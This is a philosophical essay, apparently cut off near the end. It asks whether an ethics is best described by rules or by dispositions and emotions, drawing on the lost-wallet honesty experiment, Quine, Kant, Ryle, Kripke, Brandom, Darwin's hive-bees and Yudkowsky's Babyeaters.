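# Moral rules or psychological tendencies: at which level to describe the ethics of a mind

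## The question and the terms it needs

We can describe the ethics of a person or an animal by listing the moral rules that its conduct conforms to, or by identifying the dispositions, emotions and instincts that produce the conduct. People often do both, saying for example that a neighbour never lies and that she is soft-hearted. Both descriptions can be true. The questions are whether a list of rules could by itself amount to an ethics, what such a list would leave out, and which kind of description is more informative about the person or animal.

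A stranger finds a wallet in the street and emails the owner to return it. The act conforms to the rule "return what is not yours". It also comes from a tendency: the finder is prone to guilt at the thought of the owner's loss, and writing the email prevents that guilt. The tendency in turn comes from processes in the brain, so a physiologist could in principle describe the same act by the brain areas that become active when the finder pictures the owner, the chemistry of those areas, and the path from there to the hand typing the email. All three descriptions can be true, but each leaves something out, since the rule doesn't cover the finder's feelings and a description of neurons need not include ownership.

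### Three questions

Discussions of the subject often run together three questions, about coherence, completeness and information.

The question of coherence is whether it makes sense to specify an ethics by rules alone. A list of rules may be coherent as a record of conduct and still fail to specify a mind, because it leaves out the abilities needed to act on the rules. For example, a creature that acts on "return what is not yours" has to notice a lost wallet, see that it belongs to someone else and be moved to return it.

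Whether a description of someone's ethics is complete is a separate question. Suppose two clerks return every wallet they find, but one would feel wretched if she forgot to return one and the other would shrug. A description of the rules they follow would give them the same ethics. That description is incomplete if remorse is part of a person's ethics rather than something that only accompanies it.

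The question of information is which description predicts and explains more. An incomplete description can do very well by this measure. A tide table leaves out the moon and gravity, but a harbour master would rather have it than a treatise on gravitation. Someone could therefore hold that a set of rules is an incomplete account of a mind's ethics but the most useful one, or that it is complete but explains nothing.

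### The terms

A *moral imperative*, or *moral rule*, is a general statement of what one must or must not do, such as "do not take what belongs to another". A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way under certain conditions. Even while asleep, the finder has the disposition to feel guilty, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely on a shelf.

An *emotion* is a state such as guilt, disgust or sympathy that appraises a situation and prepares the agent to act. Guilt over the wallet involves an appraisal (the owner is worse off, and it would be my doing) and a readiness to put things right. An *instinct* is a disposition that develops reliably in a species without teaching. *Morality and Evolution 6*, a 2014 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, argues that an instinct need not have a fixed behaviour as its content. On its account, people evolved dispositions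 to acquire beliefs and behaviours in particular ways, and they get the moral norms themselves from the society that raises them. A tendency to feel guilt might then be instinctive, while feeling it about other people's wallets is learned.

A *level of description* is a choice of which variables to use in describing a system and which to leave out. Cognitive scientists have worked out more elaborate schemes of levels for their own purposes. *Reduction* means explaining a higher-level description in terms of a lower-level one. If the finder's proneness to guilt fully explained why her conduct conforms to the rule, the rule would reduce to that proneness, which might in turn reduce to facts about her brain. After a successful reduction, the higher-level description is still true and may still be more convenient to use.

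Conduct can be explained by its history as well as by reducing it to a mechanism. A *proximate explanation* gives the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, and an *ultimate explanation* gives the evolutionary history that put the mechanism there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* makes a similar distinction between "proximal" and "distal" explanations, but it counts culture as well as evolution among the distal ones. The finder's guilt is a proximate explanation of why she returned the wallet. The ultimate explanation includes whatever made such guilt advantageous to her ancestors, which she doesn't need to know.

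The last term is *intervention*, a deliberate change to one variable, made to see what else changes with it. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a large real-world version of the wallet example. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. They told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet round the corner, then hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a grocery list and the business cards of an invented owner, and most also held a key. The experimenters randomly varied whether the wallet also held money, usually the local equivalent of $13.45, and waited up to 100 days for an email to the owner.

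Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the experimenters also used wallets containing $94.15, the rates were 46 per cent for no money, 61 per cent for the smaller sum and 72 per cent for the larger. Leaving the key out of a wallet with money in it lowered reporting by about 9 percentage points.

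"Return what is not yours" applies equally to all these wallets, so a description that stops at the rule gives no reason to expect people to treat them differently. Adding clauses to the rule until it fitted the figures would only restate the pattern. Cohn and colleagues explain the pattern by two motives, concern for the owner and an aversion to seeing oneself as a thief. The key is good evidence of concern for the owner, because it is valuable only to him. The evidence for the other motive is less direct. In separate surveys, people imagined receiving one of the wallets and rated how much keeping it would feel like stealing, and their ratings were higher when the wallet held more money. Those people were not the employees at the counters, and the surveys did not measure guilt. The guilt in the example above therefore remains a supposition, although something close to it has support. Fear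 of punishment seems a less likely explanation, because neither security cameras nor bystanders nor differences in American lost-property law accounted for the effect of the money.

It would be too quick to conclude that a psychological description always predicts better. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to forecast the American results, and on average they expected reporting to fall as the money rose, from 73 per cent to 65 and then 55. These forecasters were reasoning about motives. They had the wrong motives, or the wrong weights on them, with far too much given to self-interest. The bare rule, which implies no change at all, would have come closer than they did. (A sample of 279 academic economists forecast 69, 69 and 66 per cent, which is nearly flat.)

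### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Conduct *fits* a rule when it conforms to the rule. A rule *guides* conduct when a representation of the rule helps to cause the conduct. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but the law does not guide it, because the stone has no representation of the law. Suppose a chess player is about to slide a bishop straight up the board, remembers that bishops move only diagonally, and puts it back. Her next move fits the rule, and the rule also guides it, because she would have moved differently if she had not known the rule.

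The distinction comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two systems of English grammar that are "extensionally equivalent", meaning they pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another school learn it from the other, and all end up speaking alike. Both systems fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from some remnants of schoolwork.

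The example applies to morals with little change. One child learns the rule "return what is not yours", and another learns "do with people's things what their owners would want". A third learns no rule but feels uneasy with someone else's wallet in her pocket. All three return the wallet, so we cannot distinguish them by counting returned wallets.

Quine had a strict test for which rule, if any, guides a person. The person must know the rule and be able to state it. He was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose followers held that speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind even when they cannot state it. Quine did not claim that this was impossible, but he wanted evidence. The difference between two equivalent grammars would have to show up in speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances, beyond their verdicts on which sentences are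 well formed. For instance, they might accept some inferences or transformations of a sentence and reject others. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this criticism adequately, but argues that he did not.

A definition of guidance by "a representation that helps to cause the conduct" is looser than Quine's because it includes representations that the agent cannot put into words. This makes it useful for young children and animals, who state no rules. It also carries the burden of proof that Quine placed on Chomsky. Anyone who credits a creature with an unspoken moral rule needs some evidence that the creature represents the rule and that its behaviour does not merely happen to fit it.

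Quine also defended dispositions against the complaint that they are too vague to be useful. Chomsky had objected that the probability of a speaker producing any given sentence is practically zero, whatever the language. Quine replied that solubility would be a useless notion too if it meant the probability of something dissolving whether or not it is in water. A disposition has to be defined relative to circumstances. The chance that a given person will return a wallet this afternoon is close to zero because hardly anyone finds one, but this doesn't make her less honest, since her honesty depends on what she would do if she found one.

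### Hume and Kant

The contrast between rules and tendencies is much older than Quine. Accounts of it usually start with the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) and the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804).

Hume wrote in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". On his account, to find a character virtuous is to feel a particular kind of pleasure in contemplating it, and to find it vicious is to feel a particular unease. His main argument, in the previous section, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, is that morals move people to act or hold them back, and reason alone can do neither, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. He also gave the example of an acorn that falls from an oak and grows into a tree that overtops and kills its parent. The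 two trees stand in the same relation as a child who kills a parent and that parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that blaming someone cannot consist in using reason to detect that relation.

Even so, Hume thought it absurd to suppose that people have a separate original instinct for every duty, since the number of our duties is "in a manner, infinite". He concluded that a few general principles must produce them all. This is an early argument for preferring the lower level of description because it is more economical. Hume also gave reason a role in moral judgment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains, in his account we use reason to work out the likely effects of a character trait, and sentiment then supplies the approval or disapproval.

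Kant put the source of moral law in reason. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he argued that a law such as "thou shalt not lie" holds for every rational being, not only for humans, so it cannot be based on human nature or circumstances. He also distinguished actions that merely conform to duty from actions done for the sake of the law, and held that only the latter have moral worth. A prudent shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child, conforms to duty but acts for his own advantage. Quine's distinction is similar but does not depend on moral worth, since a person can be guided by a wicked or trivial rule.

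Kant thought we could never be completely certain from experience that someone had acted from duty alone, even in a single case, because a hidden impulse of self-love might always have been the real cause. The same doubt applies to every attempt to infer a guiding rule from outward behaviour.

The two men disagreed less about how people actually make moral judgements than their reputations suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant in the 1760s was close to the British writers who based morality on feeling. Even after he broke with them, he remarked in his notes that their theories gave compelling empirical explanations of how we judge actions, but he denied that the theories could justify those judgements.

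### Describing an ethics and endorsing it

An account of how a mind works does not settle what anyone ought to do. Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a demolition crew about to blow up an old factory when a thermal monitor picks up what is probably a person inside. The crew should obviously stop, but reaching that conclusion from the monitor's reading also requires a bridging premise, that one should not do what will kill an innocent person.

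Facts about moral psychology need bridging premises too. Roughly half of the employees wrote to the owner of a wallet with money in it, but this does not show that the other half did wrong. If guilt is what moves people to return wallets, that does not make returning them any more or less of a duty. Some philosophers argue that learning where a moral belief comes from can be a reason to distrust it. They must also defend a premise about which origins make a belief unreliable, and that premise cannot be established by psychology alone.

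Rules and dispositions are two ways to describe a creature's ethics, whether or not anyone else should share it. One could describe a code of blood revenge by its rules about who must avenge whom and within what limits, or by the anger and pride that keep it going. Either description could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to take revenge.

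## Philosophical arguments about rules and dispositions

Kant's account of what a moral imperative is gives grounds to think that describing an ethics by its rules alone leaves something out, even though his view that morality comes from reason might seem to support doing so.

### Laws and imperatives

For Kant, an imperative is the form that a moral law takes for a being that may fail to follow it. A perfectly good will, he wrote, would be subject to the same laws as any other, but nobody could think of the laws as obliging it, because by its own constitution only the idea of the good can move it. Imperatives and the word "ought" therefore do not apply to God's will, or to any other will that is holy in this sense.

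On Kant's view, therefore, anyone who describes a mind by a list of imperatives has already assumed something about its inclinations. If the finder of the wallet is under the imperative "return what is not yours", she has, or could have, some inclination against returning it. The same imperative applies whether she is greedy or too shy to write to a stranger, so it does not identify the inclination. A greedy finder is most likely to fail when the wallet is full of money, while a shy one might take any wallet to the police but never email the owner.

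One could try to avoid the problem by replacing imperatives with descriptive laws such as "she returns what is not hers". Such a law does not assume that she is tempted, but it is false if she sometimes gives in to temptation, and when it is true, something about her makes it true. Even the holy will follows the law because of what Kant calls its "subjective constitution".

Kant's argument shows that a list of rules is incomplete as an account of any mind for which the rules are oughts. It does not show that the list is incoherent, because someone may write a code in the imperative simply as a convenient record of conduct, and such a record implies nothing about temptation.

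The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle came close to Kant's conclusion for a different reason. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he claimed that moral imperatives have no place in the lives of saints or complete sinners, because saints have finished learning how to behave and complete sinners have not begun. He compared imperatives to banisters for toddlers. A conscientious adult may remind herself of a maxim when a situation puzzles her, but she then briefly becomes a learner again.

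Kant holds that even a well-brought-up adult remains subject to imperatives as long as she has inclinations that could lead her astray. Ryle holds that most of her good conduct has nothing to do with imperatives, and that appealing to principles a great deal is a sign that she does not know how to act.

### The regress of rules

Ryle gave rules this minor role because of a regress argument, which he connected with a puzzle by the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a Tortoise that accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

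(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal, and challenges Achilles to force it to do so by logic. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs another statement (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says there are several million more to come.

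The same thing could happen with a moral rule. Suppose someone finds a wallet and accepts that people must return what belongs to others and that the wallet belongs to someone else, but does not conclude that she must return it. Teaching her that if both statements are true then she must return the wallet will not help, because it only gives her a third statement to accept without using it. She lacks the ability to go from the statements to the conclusion. Ryle held that knowing a rule of inference is this kind of ability, which people show by reasoning well, whether or not they can recite the rule.

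Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, turned the puzzle into an argument about intelligent conduct in general. He argued against the view, which he called the "intellectualist legend", that an act is intelligent only because the agent has first considered a proposition about what to do.

1. Suppose that every intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier act of considering a rule.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. A man who is about to swim out to someone drowning has to think of a suitable maxim, and it would be silly of him to think of a recipe.
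3. So if he considers the right rule intelligently, he must already have considered, intelligently, how to choose among rules.
4. That earlier act needs another before it, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin.
5. People do act intelligently. Some intelligent acts must therefore not depend on any earlier consideration of a rule.

An agent who has chosen the right rule still has to judge how it applies to the case, because a general rule cannot specify every detail of a situation. Ryle's example is a soldier who accepts all the strategic principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, but is still not a good general. Similarly, someone who accepts the rule "return what is not yours" has to judge whether a coin on the pavement counts as somebody's property, and whether leaving a wallet with a careless receptionist counts as returning it. A second rule about how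 to apply the first would also be general, so applying it would also take judgment. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) gives the example of instructions that call for a screwdriver, which are useless to anyone who does not know how to use one. He concludes that people must be able to exercise at least some skills without instructions.

Ryle considered the reply that a good person knows the rules of conduct "implicitly", without ever putting them into words. He objected that a fool could have the same implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. This objection is convincing if implicit knowledge is information that the agent has to look up, but less so if the rule is part of the mechanism that produces the conduct. A pocket calculator, for example, adds without looking up a rule for applying the rules of addition, because its circuits are built to add.

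The calculator shows how a regress can stop, but it stops at something that works in a certain way without further instructions, which in a person would be a disposition. So defenders of implicit rules can keep their rules only if they also accept dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that "knowledge-that" in Ryle's argument means considering instructions, such as recipes, to guide one's actions. His argument therefore does not rule out unspoken representations that help cause conduct without anyone considering them.

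Ryle thought that only some dispositions count as intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without mistakes, but nobody calls them intelligent, because they meet standards without applying them. A person who applies a standard is ready to notice and correct her lapses, to repeat and improve on her successes, and to learn from other people's examples. Ryle therefore distinguished drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces skills. Army recruits learn to slope arms by drill, but they learn to read maps by training, which also teaches them to judge their own performance.

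### Whether ethics can be codified

Even if the regress holds, a complete list of moral rules could exist for people with the skill to apply it. Moral particularists, of whom the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that there is such a list. As Nate Jackson summarises Dancy's position in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, there are few if any true moral principles, and good moral judgement does not need them. On this view, an act is justified by the features that matter in the particular situation, and the same feature may matter differently in another situation.

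Promises are a standard example. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) describes someone who breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend to help the victim of a car accident. A pluralist, who believes in several moral principles, can say that the principle about helping outweighs the one about promises in this case. A particularist goes further and denies that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act. A promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it.

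This dispute is mainly about what is right and wrong, rather than what a given person thinks is right and wrong. The parallel question about minds is whether any list of rules would match the verdicts of a person with good moral judgement. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that none would. However subtle a code someone drew up, they would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to them.

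This view is based on the claim that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the actions that fall under a concept such as "wrong" need not share any natural (that is, non-moral) property. If all wrong actions did share one, we could state a rule by naming it. Particularists support the claim with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game". One game may resemble a second in one way, and the second may resemble a third in another way, without all games sharing a single feature. Perhaps wrong actions are alike only in this overlapping way.

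The Canberra philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how new information changes our moral verdicts. If we learn that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. If we then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, we judge the act right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again. Our verdicts respond to facts that we can describe without moral words.

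The main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, as Tsu reports it, starts from the observation that people learn a moral word from a limited number of examples, yet can then apply it to cases they have never met. They argue that the best explanation is that people have picked up something the cases have in common. This pattern may be very complicated, and it may be a disjunction. For example, every game might have at least one of the properties F1, F2 or F3. But if there were no pattern, nobody could have learned the word.

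Tsu collects four replies:

- If the pattern is very complicated, someone needs to explain how a limited mind learns it, and if it is simple, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it.
- Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn many concepts from typical examples. They recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, which is hard to explain if they check both for the same common property.
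- People may learn defaults, meaning generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Told that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.
- What unites the cases may lie in the people who judge them. On McDowell's view, competent users of a moral word share interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous or similar to what, and someone without these could not go on to new cases correctly.

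Tsu illustrates the last reply with an elderly man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. In China people would see this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why people call them filial.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that moral words apply because of how things are, so anyone who judges two similar acts differently owes an explanation. People who object to contraception as unnatural, for example, have to explain why they do not object to spectacles. Tsu answers that we sometimes apply one word consistently to very different things. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. The example is weaker than it seems, because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short and complete rule for using the word. Tsu considers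 such disjunctions trivial, and they may be trivial in a theory of what makes actions wrong, but they can be very useful for describing a person. "He won't steal, kill or lie" is a disjunctive account of what the man thinks wrong, and it could predict much of what he does.

The argument from learning shows that all the actions a given person calls "wrong" have at least one thing in common. Her brain is a finite mechanism, and these actions all produce that verdict in a mechanism like hers. But this describes her disposition. A list of rules would have to pick out the same actions without mentioning her responses, and the argument does not guarantee that a usable list of that kind exists. Tsu does not show that there is no such list, either. He presents his defence of particularism as limited, and McDowell claims only that the actions themselves need not share a pattern.

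*Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) quotes McKeever and Ridge, who oppose particularism and think that a person of practical wisdom has internalised a "finite and manageable set" of principles that cover all of morality without exceptions. McKeever and Ridge also raise an objection to particularism known as flattening. If no feature has a fixed moral importance, then pain seems to be on a level with the colour of someone's shoelaces, since either might matter in one situation and not in another. Hicks (2014) notes that Dancy and others have tried to account for the difference between such features, while Alan Thomas accepted that the moral landscape is flat.

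Almost everyone attends to pain before shoelaces when making moral judgements, so it is hard to believe that people treat all considerations as equally relevant until they know the context. Defaults would explain why pain gets this priority without requiring exceptionless rules. Someone who believes by default that causing pain is wrong will be alert to pain, and will need a special reason to overlook it at the dentist's. We could learn a great deal about her from a list of her defaults, but the list would not include every exception she would accept. For the rest, we would have to rely on her judgement, which is a disposition.

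### What dispositions leave undecided

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument against the view that dispositions are fundamental and rules only roughly summarize them. Kripke, an American philosopher, presented it as an argument that had struck him while reading Wittgenstein.

Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything she did before that fits both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Kripke made three objections to an obvious answer, which is that she was disposed all along to say 125.

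A person's dispositions are finite, whereas addition has an answer for every pair of numbers. Some numbers are so large that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions also include errors. If she regularly forgets to carry, she is disposed to give some wrong answers, and an account based on her dispositions alone would have to count these as correct answers to a different calculation. A third objection to such an account is that a disposition concerns what she will say, while meaning addition concerns what she *should* say. Even a perfectly reliable disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 would not by itself make 125 the right answer.

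All three objections apply to morals. The rules "return what is not yours" and "return what is not yours unless it would make you rich for life" both fit the conduct of anyone who has never found a fortune. A person may have no settled disposition about cases too strange for her to understand. As for errors, suppose an employee like those in the lost-wallet experiment fails to write to the owner about half the time. A description of his dispositions can include this failure rate, but we can't tell from the description whether he has a rule about returning wallets and often breaks it, or has no such rule.

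The objection from finitude is the easiest to answer, because ordinary dispositions also cover more cases than will ever occur. A glass is fragile with respect to endlessly many possible blows, and we still call it fragile. The objection from error is harder. We could answer it by describing what the employee would do under ideal conditions, when he was rested, attentive and unafraid, but we would have to say which conditions are ideal. If we choose those in which he keeps the rule, we have used the rule to identify the disposition. The third objection matters less to someone who only wants to describe an ethics. She can leave open whether returning wallets is correct, but she has to say what the employee himself treats as correct, because otherwise she cannot call anything he does a lapse.

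### Emotion as the basis of moral dispositions

An older complaint about dispositions is that they explain nothing. A candidate in a play by Molière says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and "he helped because he is disposed to be kind" can sound much the same. This explanation does imply that he was not merely showing off and will probably help again, but it leaves out what about him produces the help. Philosophers call the property that underlies a disposition its *categorical basis*. The basis of a glass's fragility is its microscopic structure.

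*Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues by elimination that emotion is the basis of moral dispositions. It assumes motivational internalism, the view that sincerely thinking one ought to do something consists at least partly in having some motivation to do it. On this view, every moral judgement involves a disposition to act.

The disposition cannot be its own basis, because it explains nothing to say that I am disposed to go for a walk because I am disposed to go for a walk. A desire cannot be the basis either if, as many philosophers think, a desire is itself a disposition to act. Wanting to know the news, for example, partly consists in being disposed to watch a channel one considers reliable. Perceptions and factual beliefs also cannot be the basis. Seeing that someone is injured triggers the disposition to help, much as a blow triggers the breaking of a glass,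 but not everyone who sees an injured person is disposed to help.

Some philosophers and psychologists believe in an inborn moral code, which would explain why people judge unfamiliar cases quickly and often alike. The paper rejects such a code as the basis of moral dispositions because it would be a set of moral beliefs, and on the internalist view moral beliefs are themselves dispositions that need a basis. This leaves emotion as the basis. Most people are disposed to help the injured because the sight of injury distresses them, and a psychopath may lack this disposition because he doesn't feel that distress.

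The paper also offers positive evidence for the role of emotion in moral judgement. People often notice that they want to avoid a smell because it disgusts them, or to help someone because they feel distress. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who had lost much of their emotion through brain injury and could not choose between courses of action, although their other mental abilities were largely intact. If people have similar emotions, that could also explain why their judgements are quick and similar, without an inborn code. Someone's aversion to pushing an innocent person in front of a runaway trolley, even to save five others, fits the rule against using people merely as means, but on this account the aversion produces the judgement, not the rule.

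Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, report an objection to basing moral judgement on emotion, made by defenders of an inborn "moral grammar". These defenders argue that people must work out who did what to whom, and whether it was intentional, before they can feel indignant about an act. They conclude that this processing produces the moral judgement and that the emotion follows. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because one can work out that a man pushed another deliberately without yet judging that he did wrong. But the argument does suggest that emotion cannot be the whole basis of moral judgement. The same distress at a road death will lead people to blame the driver or sympathise with them, depending on whether the driver meant to kill, so something other than the distress must register the intention.

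The paper's account of calm moral thought has a more serious difficulty. A man can believe that he ought to give to charity while feeling nothing. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* replies that he need feel distress only when he sees people suffering hardship, which he doesn't for most of the day. This is a sensible description of him, but it makes his emotion unlike the structure of a glass, which is there all the time. The man is always prone to distress, but that proneness is another disposition, and its basis presumably lies in his nervous system.

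An argument by elimination also has to consider every candidate. An inborn code could be an unconscious procedure for sorting actions rather than a set of beliefs, and the argument against moral beliefs would not apply to such a procedure. The theory might also fit any result. For example, to explain why psychopaths approve of killing one person to save five, the paper suggests that they may take pleasure in the idea of the best outcome. To test whether every judgement has an emotion behind it, researchers need a way to detect the emotion without relying on the judgement.

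An explanation that stops at an emotion is still better than one that stops at "he is disposed to be kind", because it lets us make predictions that the word "kind" does not. If we know that a man helps because the sight of suffering distresses him, we can predict that he will do less for people he never sees. A man who helped out of pride would do less when nobody was watching.

### Two ways to fail

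The American philosopher Robert Brandom combined these arguments in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He asked what makes a creature subject to a norm, a standard by which its performances count as correct or incorrect, and described two mistaken answers. "Regulism" treats every norm as an explicit rule. It fails because a rule can itself be applied correctly or incorrectly, so each rule would need another to govern its application. "Regularism" treats a norm as only a regularity in behaviour. It fails because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, and whatever the creature does next will fit some of them, so nothing it does could count as a mistake.

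A mixed account might avoid both failures. Suppose the finder of the wallet has a rule about other people's property, stated or unstated, and her upbringing has given her the skill to apply it without further rules. She is also disposed to correct herself. If she forgets the wallet in a drawer and finds it a week later, she feels guilty and writes to the owner to apologize.

This account escapes the regress because the series of rules ends in a skill. It also partly escapes the problem of mere regularities. The two clerks in the earlier example can have the same record of returned and unreturned wallets, even though one would feel wretched about a forgotten wallet and the other would shrug. Only the first regards an unreturned wallet as a lapse. Their reactions are evidence of which rule, if any, each holds herself to, which could not be learned from a count of wallets. Emotion therefore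 does more than move people to act, since guilt also helps to separate a person's mistakes from her exceptions.

But guilt can be mistaken. People sometimes feel guilty about things they do not believe were wrong, such as surviving an accident in which others died. They may then correct the guilt, itself a correction, by telling themselves it is misplaced, and they can be wrong about that too. If a person's rule is whatever her corrections imply, Kripke's objection from error applies again, this time to the corrections. Brandom accepted a consequence of this kind. He held that norms are implicit in practices in which people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, that this treatment can itself be correct or incorrect, and that no description in wholly non-normative terms can capture these practices.

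Merely describing an ethics requires less than Brandom demanded. We can take a creature's rule to be the one that best fits its conduct, its corrections, its regrets and the reproaches it accepts from others. Often one candidate fits much better than the rest, but not always. Suppose everyone in a village keeps the coins they find on the beach, and nobody has ever felt uneasy about it or reproached anyone for it. The rule "return what is not yours, except on the beach" fits them exactly, but so does "return what is not yours" together with a shared belief that the sea owns whatever it washes up. To choose between the two descriptions, we would have to find out what the villagers believe about the sea, or see what they do when a coin on the sand is marked with somebody's name.

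## Imagined species whose ethics is given as a rule

Someone who invents a species can give it any moral rule, including one that no human society has followed. Charles Darwin imagined people with the instincts of hive-bees, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined aliens who think it good to eat most of their children. Darwin started with the instincts and worked out what rule they would produce, while Yudkowsky had the much harder task of finding instincts that could produce a rule he had already chosen.

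### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He thought these consciences could differ, just as animals with a sense of beauty admire very different things. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of a hive, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. In real hives, worker bees kill the drones, which are their brothers, and queens kill daughter queens.

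Darwin's example makes most sense if the women have a bee's evolutionary history as well as its home, since a human girl who grew up in a hive would still have human instincts. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Lillehammer points out that Darwin did not distinguish a change in the creatures' surroundings from a change in the creatures themselves.

Darwin also explained how such a creature would come to think in terms of duty. Some instincts last, while others, such as hunger, are strong for a short time and leave no vivid memory. An animal that remembers its past will sometimes recall following a brief impulse instead of a lasting social instinct, and the memory will make it dissatisfied or even miserable. It then has what Darwin called an "inward monitor", a sense that it would have been better to follow the social instinct, and he took this to be the meaning of "ought". On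 this account, a bee-woman who spared her brother in a moment of pity would later feel remorse.

This explanation depends on which instinct lasts. Darwin described the workers' feeling towards the drones as hatred. If that hatred arises only when it is time to kill them, and the sisters are fond of their brothers for the rest of the year, his own theory implies that a bee-woman will regret killing hers. For his theory to make the killing a duty, she must have either a lasting hatred of her brothers or a lasting concern for the hive, together with the knowledge that killing them helps it. Both would produce the rule "kill your brothers", but only a bee-woman who cared about the hive might spare them in a year when it could easily feed them.

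The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature* quotes an 1874 letter from Darwin to the American philosopher Francis Abbott. Darwin wrote that one could say the lower social animals are under an obligation not to make a habit of killing each other, because their societies could not exist otherwise. He added that most people would call this instinct, and suggested that the obligation would remain largely instinctive even after the animals had begun to approve and disapprove of their own conduct. On this view, a species' conduct fits a rule long before any of its members can deliberately follow it.

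The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick expected intelligence to make more difference. He wrote in 1872 that a "superior bee" would aspire to a milder solution of the population question. Darwin doubted this, because humans are intelligent and many human societies had limited their numbers by killing infant girls.

The Irish writer and campaigner Frances Power Cobbe thought the bees showed that something was badly wrong with Darwin's whole theory. In her 1871 essay *Darwinism in Morals*, she argued that if conscience came from natural selection, it would be only a "provincial prejudice" of this little world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it. Darwin answered that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community. Lillehammer notes that this answer would commit Darwin to approving of human infanticide too, unless he could show that people had not acquired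 the practice for the good of their own community.

Lillehammer states the general worry that if we had evolved differently, we would have had different ethical beliefs even if the ethical facts had been the same, so we seem to have little reason to trust the beliefs we have. He lists Sharon Street (2006) among the philosophers who think that evolution bears on whether our ethical beliefs reliably follow the facts. Richard Joyce, also on the list, agrees with Cobbe that an evolved moral sense would weaken our grounds for confidence in morality. He accepts that the moral sense evolved and gives up much of that confidence, whereas Cobbe rejected Darwin's theory in order to keep it.

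This dispute is about whether moral beliefs are justified. Both sides can accept Darwin's descriptive claim that if conscience grows out of instincts, a species with different instincts will have different rules. According to Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*, Cobbe began with a theory of morality based on duty, but from the 1870s she gave more weight to the emotions, especially sympathy, partly because of her debate with Darwin.

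### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* (2009) is the first part of *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he wrote "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", the study of what morality is if minds are part of nature. The crew of a human starship meet crystalline aliens, whom they call Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children, and the adults eat about ninety-nine of them. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest as they are eaten. Their parents love them, but the Babyeaters regard overcoming this love as the central truth of life, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

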